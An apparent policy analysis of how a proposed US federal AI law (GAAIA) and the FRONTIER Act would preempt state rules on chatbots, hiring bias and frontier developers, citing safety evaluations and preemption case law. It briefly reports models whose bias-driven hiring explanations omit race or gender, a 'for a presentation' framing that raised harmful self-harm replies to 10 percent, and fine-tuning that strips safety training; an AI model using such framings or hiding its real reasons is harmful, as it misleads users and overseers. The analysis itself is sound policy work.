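A filter can look for danger in the user's message, the chatbot's reply, or both. It can block a reply, trigger a banner or alert a human reviewer. It can also rewrite an unsafe reply instead of refusing to answer, as *CR4T* (2026) proposes for teenagers. None of these actions changes the chatbot's own weights.

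*aipsy-judge* (2026) tests a model trained specifically to screen chatbot conversations. Across 3,000 turns, it detected 92 percent of crises but only 49 percent of all the failures in the chatbots' replies. An ordinary model used for comparison caught 22 percent of the failures. A startup could reasonably use such a filter to decide when to show a crisis line, but the filter would miss about half of the bad replies. The figures depend on ratings corrected by a single psychologist, and another expert might have judged some replies differently.

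*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examines 20,000 sessions between real users and a mental-health chatbot called Ash. Four of the six authors work for the company that makes it. Ash combines a model trained for therapeutic conversations with a separate classifier that monitors what users write.

An automated judge flagged 800 sessions for possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash's classifier had caught 456 of them. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. Even if all 456 caught sessions were genuine, the classifier missed about 15 percent of the genuine cases the judge flagged. The trained model offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed cases.

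One user had invented a code in which shapes and colors stood for self-harm and its urgency. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier did not flag the messages, but the model interpreted them correctly and provided crisis resources. This is good evidence for having a capable model behind the filter. Stamatis and colleagues did not test whether a good model rented from another company would have interpreted the code too, so the case doesn't show that every chatbot company must train its own.

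### What training adds

OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's default model in the fall of 2025 with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August 15 and October 3 versions on deliberately difficult tests. The share of acceptable replies rose from 87.4 to 93.3 percent for intent to self-harm, from 80.5 to 89.0 percent for self-harm instructions, and from 50.7 to 97.6 percent for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

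According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who reviewed 630 responses about suicide and self-harm found 52 percent fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. The company also estimated that unsatisfactory replies on these subjects had fallen by 65 percent in actual use. The 65 percent figure doesn't isolate the effect of retraining, because OpenAI had also expanded access to hotlines and begun sending sensitive conversations to safer models.

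Anthropic tested its models without a system prompt, so the results show differences between the models themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86 percent of longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56 percent for the earlier Opus 4.1. In a harder test, the models had to continue real conversations that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for Opus 4.1.

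Both companies evaluated their own work, but the gains were large enough that training probably matters a good deal. Training also has limits. When Stamatis and colleagues tested Ash's model without its classifier, it gave harmful replies to 0.4 percent of prompts about suicide and self-harm. When they added that the request was "for a presentation", the rate rose to 10 percent.

It is harder to tell how much of a chatbot's behavior comes from product design. For *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 conversations between publicly available chatbots and simulated teenagers and adults who were thinking about suicide or planning it. Character.AI and Replika, two apps sold as companions, averaged 15.1 instances of harmful behavior per conversation, compared with 5.0 for four general-purpose chatbots.

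The researchers argue that product design shapes these results, particularly design meant to keep users engaged. They may be right, but the products also run on different models. Grok 4.3 averaged 12.0 harmful instances even though it isn't a companion app, while Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4. The study also included three Character.AI characters that used the same model: a therapist, a best friend and a bully. Each averaged at least 12, so changing the character was not enough to make the product safe, though none of the three was a serious attempt at a safer design.

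Labs increasingly change the product and the model together. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use the notes. Together, the notes and the training improved safe responses by 39 percent in tests where signs of suicide or self-harm risk were spread over several conversations. OpenAI did not measure the effects separately. If a state required this kind of protection, a court might be unable to tell whether the company had complied by changing the model or the product.

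### Bias that no single reply reveals

A filter can detect a message that tells a teenager to hurt himself, but it usually can't detect a biased hiring decision, because the bias appears only when someone compares many decisions.

Instructions don't reliably prevent bias either. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models to screen applications that differed only in signs of the applicant's race or gender. Four written warnings against discrimination almost eliminated the bias in simple tests. The researchers then added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. With these changes, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favor of Black and female applicants.

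When the models explained their decisions, they never mentioned race or gender. An employer who read the explanations would have found nothing wrong.

Karvonen and Marks got better results by intervening inside four open models while they ran. They averaged each model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, separately for examples that signaled Black people and examples that signaled white people. They used the difference between the two averages as a direction associated with race. They then shifted every new activation to the midpoint between the averages along that direction, and did the same for gender.

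This usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. The models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 points on a test of general knowledge. ARI is therefore right that a company may have to intervene inside a model to correct its bias, but wrong that the company must retrain it.

The method probably isn't development under GAAIA, since it leaves the weights unchanged. But it requires access to the model's inner workings, so the startup could not apply it to a rented model unless the lab offered it as a service. An engineer could probably get much the same result by writing the correction permanently into the weights. Job applicants would notice no difference, but that change would look like development if it happened before release.

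More recent studies give employers further reason to distrust simple fixes. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymized résumés and found that asking a model to explain its choices tended to increase bias. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran 24,024 paired tests on each of 14 models and found that the bias had reversed direction between model generations. An employer's correction for one model's bias could therefore worsen the bias when its supplier switched to a newer model.

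The employer can compare results across groups, have people review the rejected applications, change suppliers, or drop the tool. A state could require any of these steps without telling anyone how to train a model.

### Which harms require a change to the model

Changes outside the model are enough to comply with rules about the product itself, such as requirements to tell users they are talking to a machine, check their age or display a crisis line. They also work fairly well when a filter can recognize the harm in a single message or file. Anthropic, for example, compares uploads with databases of known child abuse images.

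When danger emerges gradually or indirectly, instructions and filters reduce the harm, but the outcome still depends heavily on the quality of the model. Instructions don't reliably prevent hiring bias, and an ordinary filter has little to detect. No instruction or filter in a chatbot will help if someone steals a dangerous model's weights and runs them elsewhere.

For the self-harm rule, much depends on what the state means by "must not". None of the companies in these tests eliminated harmful or inadequate replies, even by retraining the model. If the law requires reasonable precautions, a startup that chose a good model, wrote careful instructions, added a filter and referred serious cases to people would have a strong claim to have complied.

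If the law instead punished a company for every harmful reply, even the lab could not guarantee compliance. If it allowed only a very low failure rate, the startup might have to find a better-trained model, and the lab might have to train one. A developer could then argue more convincingly that the rule regulates model development. So under GAAIA, the stricter a state made its chatbot rule, the greater the risk that a court would find it preempted.

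The FRONTIER Act would largely avoid this problem, because a state could usually still tell developers to train chatbots not to encourage self-harm. GAAIA draws the boundary at a model's deployment, which is hard to apply in several common situations.

### Retraining after release

Suppose a state had ordered OpenAI in September 2025 to make ChatGPT safer for teenagers, and OpenAI had complied by releasing the October model. Millions of people were already using ChatGPT, so the retraining seems to have happened after deployment.

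But retraining changes the weights, so OpenAI could argue that the October version is a new model and that training it counts as development. GAAIA might then preempt the order if a court decided that the order specifically regulated the retraining.

If courts accepted that argument, nearly all training would count as development, because every update has its own pre-release period. If they instead treated the October version as the same model, a state could regulate how a lab trained every version of a model except the first, which would be just as strange.

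Congress could avoid this by stating how much a developer must change a model before it counts as new. The summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office lists "material modification" among GAAIA's defined terms, and the sponsors could use that term in the preemption clause.

### Use inside the lab

A lab can use a model for months before offering it to anyone else. GAAIA's definition of development begins with "acts performed or directed by a developer" on a model before its deployment, and mentions training and testing only as examples. Read broadly, the definition could include a lab's own use of an unreleased model, which most people would not call development.

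If the lab tests a new chatbot on teenage volunteers and the chatbot encourages one of them to harm himself, the state's rule would probably still apply. The rule regulates what companies offer to minors, and GAAIA defines "deploy" as making a model available for use, which the lab has arguably done for the volunteers.

The answer is less clear if only the lab's own researchers use the model. A state might want the lab to protect the weights from theft or to limit what the model can do on the lab's computers. If internal use doesn't count as deployment, GAAIA could preempt both rules. If it does, states could regulate much of what happens inside a lab before release, including some of the testing the sponsors want to put under federal rules. Congress would do better to address internal use directly than to leave it to the definition of "deploy".

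### Openly released weights

Publishing a model's weights makes the model available for copying, so it counts as deployment under GAAIA. States could then regulate any company that uses the weights to run a chatbot for children. That company could comply by adding its own instructions and filters, and it could also fine-tune the model.

The lab can do much less. It can't recall the copies, and its chatbot's filters and system prompt don't come with the weights. Any safety training stays in the weights, but someone else may be able to undo it by fine-tuning. A state that wants the lab to build protections into the model has to act before publication, which is when GAAIA would stop the state from doing so.

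State rules for AI products work better against some harms than others. A teenager could run a downloaded chatbot at home, with no company for the state to regulate, but most teenagers will probably use an ordinary product, and a state can protect them by regulating the company that offers it. With biological weapons, a single person misusing a downloaded model could cause a disaster, and rules for chatbot companies would not reach that person.

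### A customer that becomes a developer

A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model is probably developing a new model until it releases its own version, even though another lab has already deployed the original. GAAIA might therefore preempt a state rule requiring the company to fine-tune the model on clinician-approved examples.

The startup could put the same examples in its written instructions, and the state could require it to. Both chatbots might serve the same teenagers and give similar answers, but only the company that fine-tuned its model could claim that GAAIA protected its method. Some companies might fine-tune a model slightly just to make that claim. They would still have to follow state rules on how the finished chatbot treated minors, so the advantage would be limited.

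In the text of the FRONTIER Act published by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), the threshold of 10^26 operations includes "the original training run" and any fine-tuning that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". The text is unclear on whether a company that fine-tunes another company's very large model must count the original run.

If modifying someone else's published model counts as frontier development, a small company could become a frontier developer by making a cheap change. It would then have to publish a transparency report on a model whose original training it knew little about. If modification doesn't count, a company could substantially alter a frontier model without taking on any of the bill's duties for frontier developers. Congress could settle this by requiring a company that modifies another developer's model to report only on its changes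 and the tests it ran afterward.

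## How courts would decide whether a state law regulates model development

GAAIA would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model, but its sponsors did not explain how a judge should recognize such a law. Suppose again that a state forbids companies from offering minors a chatbot that encourages self-harm. The law's text regulates a product, but a company that can comply only by retraining its model will ask a court to treat the law as a rule on development.

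A judge could apply a facial test, based on what the words of the state law regulate, or a functional test, based on what the law makes companies do. The two tests often, but not always, give the same result.

| State rule | Facial test | Functional test |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must remove medical records from their training data | Falls | Falls |
| No one may offer minors a chatbot that encourages self-harm | Survives | Depends on whether filters and instructions are enough |
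| No one may offer a model that its developer did not test in a set way | Uncertain | Probably falls, unless a savings clause protects it |
| Employers may not use hiring tools that disadvantage applicants because of race | Survives | Probably survives |

### Bullock and Chilson on the word "model"

Bullock expects courts to apply a functional test. He thinks GAAIA would probably preempt any law that companies can realistically obey only by changing how they develop AI, "even if it purports to regulate deployment". He argues that courts don't let states avoid a preemption clause through clever drafting. But he admits that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so there is no firm precedent.

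The reply, *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, appeared in Neil Chilson's technology policy newsletter, *Getting Out of Control*. Chilson attributes Bullock's omission of the word "model" to state laws, which often call anyone who builds an AI product a developer. GAAIA uses "developer" only for those who train a model, fine-tune it or otherwise substantially change its weights. A startup that builds a hiring tool on a model it rents from another company is a developer under many state laws, but under GAAIA it is working with a model that has already been deployed. Much of what state legislatures call development would therefore be deployment under GAAIA, and states could go on regulating it.

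Chilson doesn't reject the functional test, but he writes that Bullock's analysis of it "could be entirely correct and still not matter much", because very few state laws have the effect of regulating *model* development. He also argues that a legislature isn't evading GAAIA when it writes a rule for finished chatbots, because the draft invites states to do that.

The correction weakens several of Bullock's examples but doesn't resolve his main concern. Even with "model" restored to every sentence, a functional test would treat a state law as regulating model development if companies could obey it only by retraining a model, and future laws may be stricter than today's.

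Chilson, who discusses this hard case only briefly, doubts that a court would "really" find that a law on AI systems "specifically" regulates model development just because it requires changes to a model. DLA Piper's *US Federal*, a law firm's analysis of the draft, also expects laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots to survive preemption. Neither can cite a court decision on the phrase, and in Bullock's precedents the courts were interpreting different wording.

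### "Expressly", "specifically" and "relating to"

Bullock compares GAAIA's phrase with a narrower one and a broader one. The narrower one is in the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, the federal law on commercial email, which preempts state laws that "expressly" regulate the use of email to send commercial messages. Bullock reads this as a facial test, so a state law is preempted only if its text explicitly regulates commercial email. A state's general trespass or fraud law can still apply to someone who sends junk email.

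Other statutes preempt any state law "relating to" a subject, as the Airline Deregulation Act does for airlines' prices, routes and services. That phrase covers any law with a "connection with" the subject or a "reference to" it. If GAAIA used the same phrase, a chatbot rule that often led labs to retrain their models would be at serious risk of preemption.

"Specifically regulating" falls somewhere between the two. "Specifically" can mean "explicitly", which would bring GAAIA close to CAN-SPAM and a facial test. But the sponsors chose not to copy CAN-SPAM's "expressly", so a company could argue that they wanted something broader.

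"Specifically" can also mean "in particular", which describes what a law is aimed at. The phrase "specifically targeting" in the draft's findings supports this meaning. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of GAAIA from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan uses the same phrase to explain the preemption clause, as if regulating and targeting were the same thing. A judge who took this view would ask what the legislature set out to control. The self-harm rule would survive, even if one lab had to retrain its model, because the state was trying to control what chatbots tell children.

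This third reading probably fits the draft best, because it gives "specifically" a meaning of its own without treating it as "expressly". It would also help Chilson more than Bullock. But judges often find a legislature's purpose hard to establish. A sponsor's summary is weak evidence of what Congress as a whole meant, and a supporter's press statement is weaker still. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said the draft preserved the ability of "states and parents to protect children". A company could accept that and still argue that states must protect children without dictating how labs train models.

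### Pigs that could not walk

Bullock relies most on *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), which concerned pigs that could not walk when they reached the slaughterhouse or that collapsed after arriving. He misdescribes it as a case about inhumanely raised pigs. The Federal Meat Inspection Act bars states from adding to or varying the federal requirements "with respect to premises, facilities and operations" at inspected slaughterhouses. Under the federal rules, a pig that couldn't walk could become food if an inspector approved it.

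California adopted stricter rules after an undercover video released by the Humane Society in 2008 showed slaughterhouse workers dragging, kicking and electrically shocking sick cows. The legislature forbade slaughterhouses to buy or receive animals that couldn't walk, to butcher them, or to sell their meat, and required slaughterhouses to euthanize them immediately. A violation could bring a year in jail and a $20,000 fine.

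The ban on sales was the hardest part to strike down. The federal government conceded that the preemption clause doesn't usually stop states from regulating a slaughterhouse's sales. The Humane Society argued that the ban applied only after the slaughterhouse had finished its operations, and at most gave it an incentive to change them.

Justice Elena Kagan (2012), in *National Meat Assn. v. Harris*, rejected this argument for a unanimous Court. She wrote that the sales ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses" to operate as the rest of the California law required. If the ban escaped preemption, she reasoned, a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in some other way, which would "make a mockery" of the preemption clause.

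Kagan treated state bans on slaughtering horses for food differently, though she did not decide whether they were valid. Under such a ban, nobody orders horses, so none arrive and the slaughterhouse does not have to change how it handles animals. But pigs would still collapse in trucks and pens under California's law, which regulated how slaughterhouses handled them.

A complete ban on offering companion chatbots to minors would resemble the horse laws, because it would keep a product from certain customers without regulating how developers train models. A law that allowed such chatbots only if their developers had trained them on state-approved examples would be much more like California's pig law.

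### Trucks and gas pipes

In *Engine Manufacturers Association v. South Coast Air Quality Management District* (2004), the state rules applied to vehicle buyers rather than manufacturers. The Clean Air Act forbids states to adopt "any standard relating to the control of emissions from new motor vehicles". The air quality agency for the Los Angeles area required operators of fleets, such as buses, garbage trucks and taxis, to choose vehicles that met its emission or fuel specifications when buying new ones. Lower courts upheld the rules because they didn't require manufacturers to build anything.

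The Supreme Court disagreed, eight to one. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that a standard is a requirement a vehicle must meet, whether the government enforces it against the maker or the buyer. A manufacturer's right to sell a federally approved truck means little if nobody may buy it. Kagan cited this decision in *Harris*, writing that it "would make no sense" to spare a rule from preemption because it addressed purchases.

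The Court left open whether some of the fleet rules might survive. A federal appeals court later upheld the rules on purchases by state and local governments, holding that those governments were acting as customers rather than regulators. By the same reasoning, a state could probably refuse to buy untested models for its own agencies, even though GAAIA has no express exemption for state purchasing.

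The third case came from Berkeley, California, which in 2019 barred gas piping from most new buildings. The Energy Policy and Conservation Act preempts state and local regulations "concerning" the energy use of many appliances, including stoves and furnaces. The California Restaurant Association sued, and Berkeley argued that it was regulating buildings, not appliances. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled against the city in *California Restaurant Association v. City of Berkeley* (2023, amended 2024). The court said a city can't do indirectly what Congress has forbidden it to do directly. It reasoned that the ordinance regulated the energy use of gas stoves because they can't use gas without a gas pipe.

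That decision is less secure than *Harris*. Several Ninth Circuit judges dissented when the full court declined to rehear the case. They argued that "energy use" is a technical measure of an appliance's design. In 2025 a federal district court in New York rejected the Ninth Circuit's reading when it upheld New York City's limits on burning fuel in new buildings.

All three preemption clauses were broader than GAAIA's. They used "with respect to", "relating to" and "concerning", and none included a word like "specifically". A court therefore can't use them to determine how much that word narrows GAAIA. They do show that a state gains little by regulating the buyer instead of the maker, or the sale instead of the manufacturing, if its rule still dictates what Congress has reserved.

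In each case, though, the government had directly regulated the subject reserved to federal law: how to treat a pig, how much a truck could pollute, or whether a stove could burn gas. The self-harm rule specifies only what a chatbot must not do, and companies can comply in several ways. Bullock's precedents are therefore less of a threat to it than to a rule that specifies a training method.

States sometimes win these cases, too. *Food, Animals, and the Constitution* (Hernández-López, 2017) surveys California's bans on selling certain animal products, including foie gras, the fattened liver of force-fed birds. The Ninth Circuit upheld the foie gras ban in 2017. The federal poultry statute preempted state "ingredient requirements", but the court decided that a feeding method is not an ingredient. In *Ross*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2023) also let California's later ban on pork from tightly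 confined pigs stand, noting that Congress had not passed any statute that might displace it.

To decide whether a state's ban on a sale is preempted, a court has to ask whether Congress reserved the activity that the state is trying to control through the ban. Banning a sale doesn't by itself settle the question. GAAIA reserves training and pre-release testing, but not the design of a chatbot's filters or interface.

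### A tiebreaker that states may have lost

If GAAIA's wording supports more than one reading, a judge may look for a rule that favors one side. The presumption against preemption long favored the states. In *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator* (1947), the Supreme Court assumed that Congress does not displace the states' traditional powers unless that is its "clear and manifest purpose". In *Altria v. Good* (2008), a case about cigarette advertising, the Court applied the presumption to an express preemption clause. It explained that when such a clause has two plausible readings, courts ordinarily choose the one that preserves state law.

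*Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust*, the 2016 decision that cast doubt on the presumption, was about municipal bankruptcy. The appeals courts have disagreed since, partly because the Court did not overrule *Altria*.

The Ninth Circuit has concluded that the presumption against preemption no longer applies to express preemption clauses. In the Berkeley case, Judge Diarmuid O'Scannlain said he ruled against the city only because that precedent kept him from applying the presumption.

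Most leading AI companies are based in California, and a company challenging one of the state's laws would probably sue there. California couldn't count on the presumption unless the Supreme Court restored it. New York and Illinois are in other circuits, so for some years courts might read the same clause more favorably to one state than another.

Even where the presumption survives, the parties would argue about what counts as a traditional state power. A developer would argue, as Frazier does, that training a model for the whole country has never been a local matter. A state would answer that it is protecting its residents from a dangerous product, which states have always done. Congress could avoid this dispute by writing a presumption into the statute, as Anthropic has proposed.

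### A ban on offering untested models

Suppose a state law says, "No one may offer an AI model in this state unless its developer tested it before release, by the method set out below, for the ability to help build biological weapons." Insurance Journal (2026) reported that GAAIA would stop states from requiring such tests, but the text of the draft is less clear.

A developer challenging the law would begin with the definition of "development", which in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) includes "evaluating and deciding, prior to deployment," whether a model meets the applicable safety or capability thresholds. The state law prescribes how developers must do this evaluation. The draft's findings also describe testing and evaluation as subjects for federal oversight.

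Under *Harris*, a court would then reject the state's claim that it regulates only what companies offer. A developer can't offer the model without performing the test, so the ban functions as a command to perform it. If the ban survived, a state could revive almost any preempted rule by putting "no one may offer a model unless" in front of it. The law might even fail a facial test, because its text describes an act that GAAIA defines as development.

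The state has a strong textual argument of its own, because the savings clause protects laws on activities "upon or after the deployment" of a model. The draft defines deployment to include offering a model, which is the only act the state has forbidden. A lab could train an untested model, study it and use it internally without breaking the state law.

*Harris* involved no savings clause protecting state laws on "offering" a product. Kagan also stressed that California's sales ban helped enforce the other commands in the same statute, whereas the hypothetical law has no other commands to enforce. The state could add that Congress knew about *Harris* when it chose the word "offering" and must have meant to allow at least some rules that the decision would otherwise forbid.

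The state's use of that word has a weakness, however. GAAIA protects laws on the "offering" of an AI "system, product, or service" that incorporates a model, but the hypothetical law refers to the model itself. The state would therefore have to rely on the more general words about activities "upon" deployment. It could rewrite the law to cover any chatbot built on an untested model, which would fit the savings clause better but would be an obvious attempt to get around the preemption clause.

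The state's reading would also preserve laws that the sponsors plainly meant to displace. GAAIA would require developers to publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model. Bullock notes that some of the draft's transparency provisions copy California's frontier law almost word for word. If every state duty that applies at release survived, California could keep enforcing its own reporting requirement alongside the federal one. The sponsors titled the section "federalization" because they wanted to avoid that overlap.

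Courts also hesitate to read a savings clause so broadly that it defeats the rest of a statute. In *United States v. Locke* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down several of Washington State's rules for oil tankers and declined to let savings clauses upset the federal scheme for regulating ships.

The developer therefore has the better argument, though not an overwhelming one. A judge could give both clauses some effect by letting states regulate what a product does once people can use it, but not the steps a developer takes beforehand. Under that reading, the testing law would be preempted, but a state could still forbid companies to offer a chatbot that gives users instructions for making a biological weapon, leaving the companies to decide how to prevent it.

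That solution is harder to apply to openly released weights. A lab that publishes its weights can't rely on filters, so it could satisfy a rule about harmful answers only by changing the model before release. The same state law might then regulate use when applied to a company that runs a chatbot, and development when applied to one that publishes weights. A court could hold that GAAIA preempts the law only as applied to the second company.

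### What "generally applicable" means

GAAIA also exempts from preemption any state law "of general applicability", but does not define the phrase. Bullock (2025) explains in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* that the basic definition, a law that does not single out AI, settles only the easy cases. For example, California's frontier law would probably not qualify because it puts duties specifically on AI companies.

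Tennessee's ELVIS Act is harder to classify. It prohibits using any technology to copy an artist's voice without permission, so its ban covers more than AI. But the legislature passed it in 2024 because AI had made convincing imitations much easier. A judge who looks only at the text would find the act generally applicable, while one who considers why the legislature passed it might not.

Bullock's other difficult category is laws written without AI in mind that burden AI more than other technologies. A privacy law, for example, might let people demand that any company delete their data. A shop can erase a customer's record in a few minutes, while an AI developer might have to retrain a model trained on it. Bullock's institute, LawAI, looked for decisions on how courts should treat such laws under an AI statute and found none that helped much.

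Arbitration law suggests how courts might decide whether a state law regulates model development. The Federal Arbitration Act lets courts refuse to enforce an arbitration agreement only on grounds that apply to contracts in general. Kentucky's highest court had ruled that someone acting under a power of attorney could not give up another person's right to a jury trial unless the document specifically allowed it. In *Kindred Nursing Centers v. Clark* (2017), the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted this rule. The rule didn't have to mention arbitration to be preempted, because giving up a jury trial is a defining feature of an arbitration agreement.

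A developer could use *Kindred* against a state law that avoided the words "artificial intelligence" but covered only software "whose behavior results from adjusting numerical weights". The case is less useful against the privacy law, which also applies to shops and hospitals. *Kindred* is also an imperfect guide because the arbitration statute protects a kind of contract from unfavorable treatment, while GAAIA protects one stage in building a product.

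The phrase "generally applicable" matters less in GAAIA than in the 2025 moratorium. Under the moratorium, a law regulating AI could easily be preempted if it wasn't generally applicable. Under GAAIA, a law that doesn't qualify for this exemption is preempted only if it specifically regulates model development. The ELVIS Act's ban on imitating a singer would probably survive as a rule on use, however courts define "general applicability".

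*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) saves from preemption generally applicable laws that "do not target artificial intelligence developers". That wording helps with the ELVIS Act, since a law can respond to AI without targeting the companies that build it. But the word "target" again raises the question of whether a judge should look at the legislature's words or its motives.

### Wording that would settle most of it

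The simplest version of the clarifying amendment Bullock wants would list the subjects states may not regulate, as the FRONTIER Act later did. Congress could also name the state laws it means to displace. The sponsors name such laws in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), but a court would have to give the list more weight if it were in the statute itself.

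If Congress preferred to keep GAAIA's broader approach, it could choose a facial test by preempting only laws that "by their terms require or forbid an act of model development". States could then enforce the self-harm rule even if a lab had to retrain its model to comply. Labs would have less protection because a state could push them toward a particular kind of training by setting a very strict standard for finished products.

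A facial test would need another sentence to cover sales bans, such as "A law that makes an act of model development a condition of offering a model regulates that act." The FRONTIER Act already has a rule like this for checks related to catastrophic risk, but only for checks by someone "other than its developer". A state could apparently require a developer to run its own tests for biological risks before release, although it could not require disclosure of the results.

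If Congress wanted a functional test instead, it should say how much a state law must affect development to be preempted. It could preempt a law on finished products only when a company cannot comply by using a reasonably available filter, instruction or other change outside the model, and require the company to prove this. A court would then have to hear evidence about what filters can do, and its findings might be out of date within a year.

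Congress would also need to separate releasing a model from offering a product built on one. GAAIA could drop the word "upon", exempt state laws on AI systems, products and services "after deployment" from preemption, and state that the exemption doesn't cover conditions on how a developer trained or tested the model. It could also treat a law as "generally applicable" if the law also covers conduct that doesn't involve AI, regardless of why the legislature passed it or how heavily it falls on AI companies. The ELVIS Act and the privacy law would both qualify.

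## State laws aimed at the building of models

Few state laws regulate how companies build AI models. Bullock reads GAAIA's preemption clause broadly and Chilson reads it narrowly, but both think it would preempt the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock thinks it would also preempt California's AB 2013, on training data, and some of the state's privacy regulations on automated decisions. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* accepts that section 7153 of those regulations and part of AB 2013 arguably regulate model development. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan also lists part of SB 942, California's law on marking AI-generated content.

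The table shows how the two House texts would apply to these six measures. No court has ruled on either text, so most entries are based on the wording. The FRONTIER Act column relies on the assumption that the bill's ban on "new substantive obligations" covers existing state laws.

| State law | GAAIA draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Mostly falls, though incident reporting might survive | Safety disclosures and incident reporting fall, whistleblower protections survive |
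| New York RAISE Act | Mostly falls, though incident reporting might survive | Safety disclosures and incident reporting fall, ownership filings uncertain |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Mostly falls, though incident reporting might survive | Safety disclosures, incident reporting and audits fall, whistleblower protections survive |
| California AB 2013 | Probably falls | Survives |
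| California SB 942 | Duty to embed hidden marks at risk, the rest survives | Survives |
| California privacy regulations, section 7153 | Uncertain | Survives |

### The three frontier laws

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. The act defines such a company as a frontier developer, and as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

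Every frontier developer has two main duties:

- It must publish a short report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, giving basic facts such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions.
- It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. If someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

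A large frontier developer must do more:

- It must publish and follow a safety plan, which explains how it tests models for catastrophic risks, reduces those risks and protects unreleased weights from theft.
- Its report on each new model must also summarize its risk assessments and their results.
- It must send the state a summary of the risks from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months.
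- It must file a statement naming its main owners, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the cost of running the program.

New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the act and up to $3 million for each later one. But these penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that failed to report an incident would break the law without facing a fine under that provision. Private citizens can't sue under the act.

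The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrower than the term suggests. The theft of a frontier model's weights would count only if it led to death or bodily injury. The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, is stricter on this point because it would require a report of the theft even if nobody had been hurt.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, uses the same computation and revenue thresholds. Bullock describes the transparency provisions of all three state laws as "substantially identical". They are similar partly because New York rewrote its law to match California's. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".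 She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

Before the act took effect, the legislature repealed the version that Perault and Ramaswamy criticized, including its requirement for safeguards against unreasonable risks. The final act requires large developers to follow the safety plans they write, but sets no standard for how safe their models must be.

Illinois added independent audits in SB 315. The auditor reviews whether a developer is complying with its own policies (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, 2026, and said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Illinois bills that pass in the spring normally take effect the following January 1, unless they set another date.

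The main differences, most of which come from the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, are these:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Ownership filing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |

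### How much of a patchwork they make

A large developer could probably write one safety plan for all three states and one report for each new model. If it reported every incident within 72 hours, it would also meet California's deadline. It would have to send California's reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to *Federal vs. State AI Law Showdown*, a blog post by the company Introl, and New York's to a new office in that state's Department of Financial Services. The developer would also file two ownership statements and pay for one audit.

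This is a modest amount of extra work for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. None of the three laws prescribes training data or a training method, so a company doesn't need a separate model for each state. Frazier's warning about "50 different training runs" doesn't apply to these laws.

State frontier laws could still diverge. New York's office can consider additional reporting requirements, and Virginia has ordered a study of licensed verifiers. Supporters of preemption can reasonably argue that Congress should act before more states adopt different rules. But states have copied one another in the existing laws, and New York dropped much of its original bill to do so.

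New York also offers a way to avoid duplicate incident reports. Its office may designate a federal reporting rule that is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A developer could then follow the federal rule and send New York a copy of each report. A developer that broke the federal rule would also violate the New York act.

GAAIA's usual deadline of 15 days probably wouldn't qualify as equivalent to New York's 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline probably would, especially since the act would cover more incidents. Congress could therefore bring New York's reporting close to a national standard without preempting the state's law. Companies would have less certainty than under a preemption clause, because the state would decide whether to designate the federal rule.

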